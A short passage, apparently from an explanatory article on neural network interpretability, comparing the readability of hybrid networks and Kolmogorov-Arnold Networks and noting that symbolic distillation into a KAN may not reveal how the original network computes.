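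The hybrid was much harder to read than a KAN, even on small formulas. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the weights, which still mix the inputs before any curve acts on them and allow many ways to produce the same output. Yu and colleagues found that a network with such weights can be as accurate as a KAN, but the result for the hybrid suggests that it can't be as readable.

A researcher could also train a KAN to reproduce an ordinary network's outputs from the same inputs, which is a form of symbolic distillation. As with modular addition, even a readable formula might not show how the original network computes its answers.
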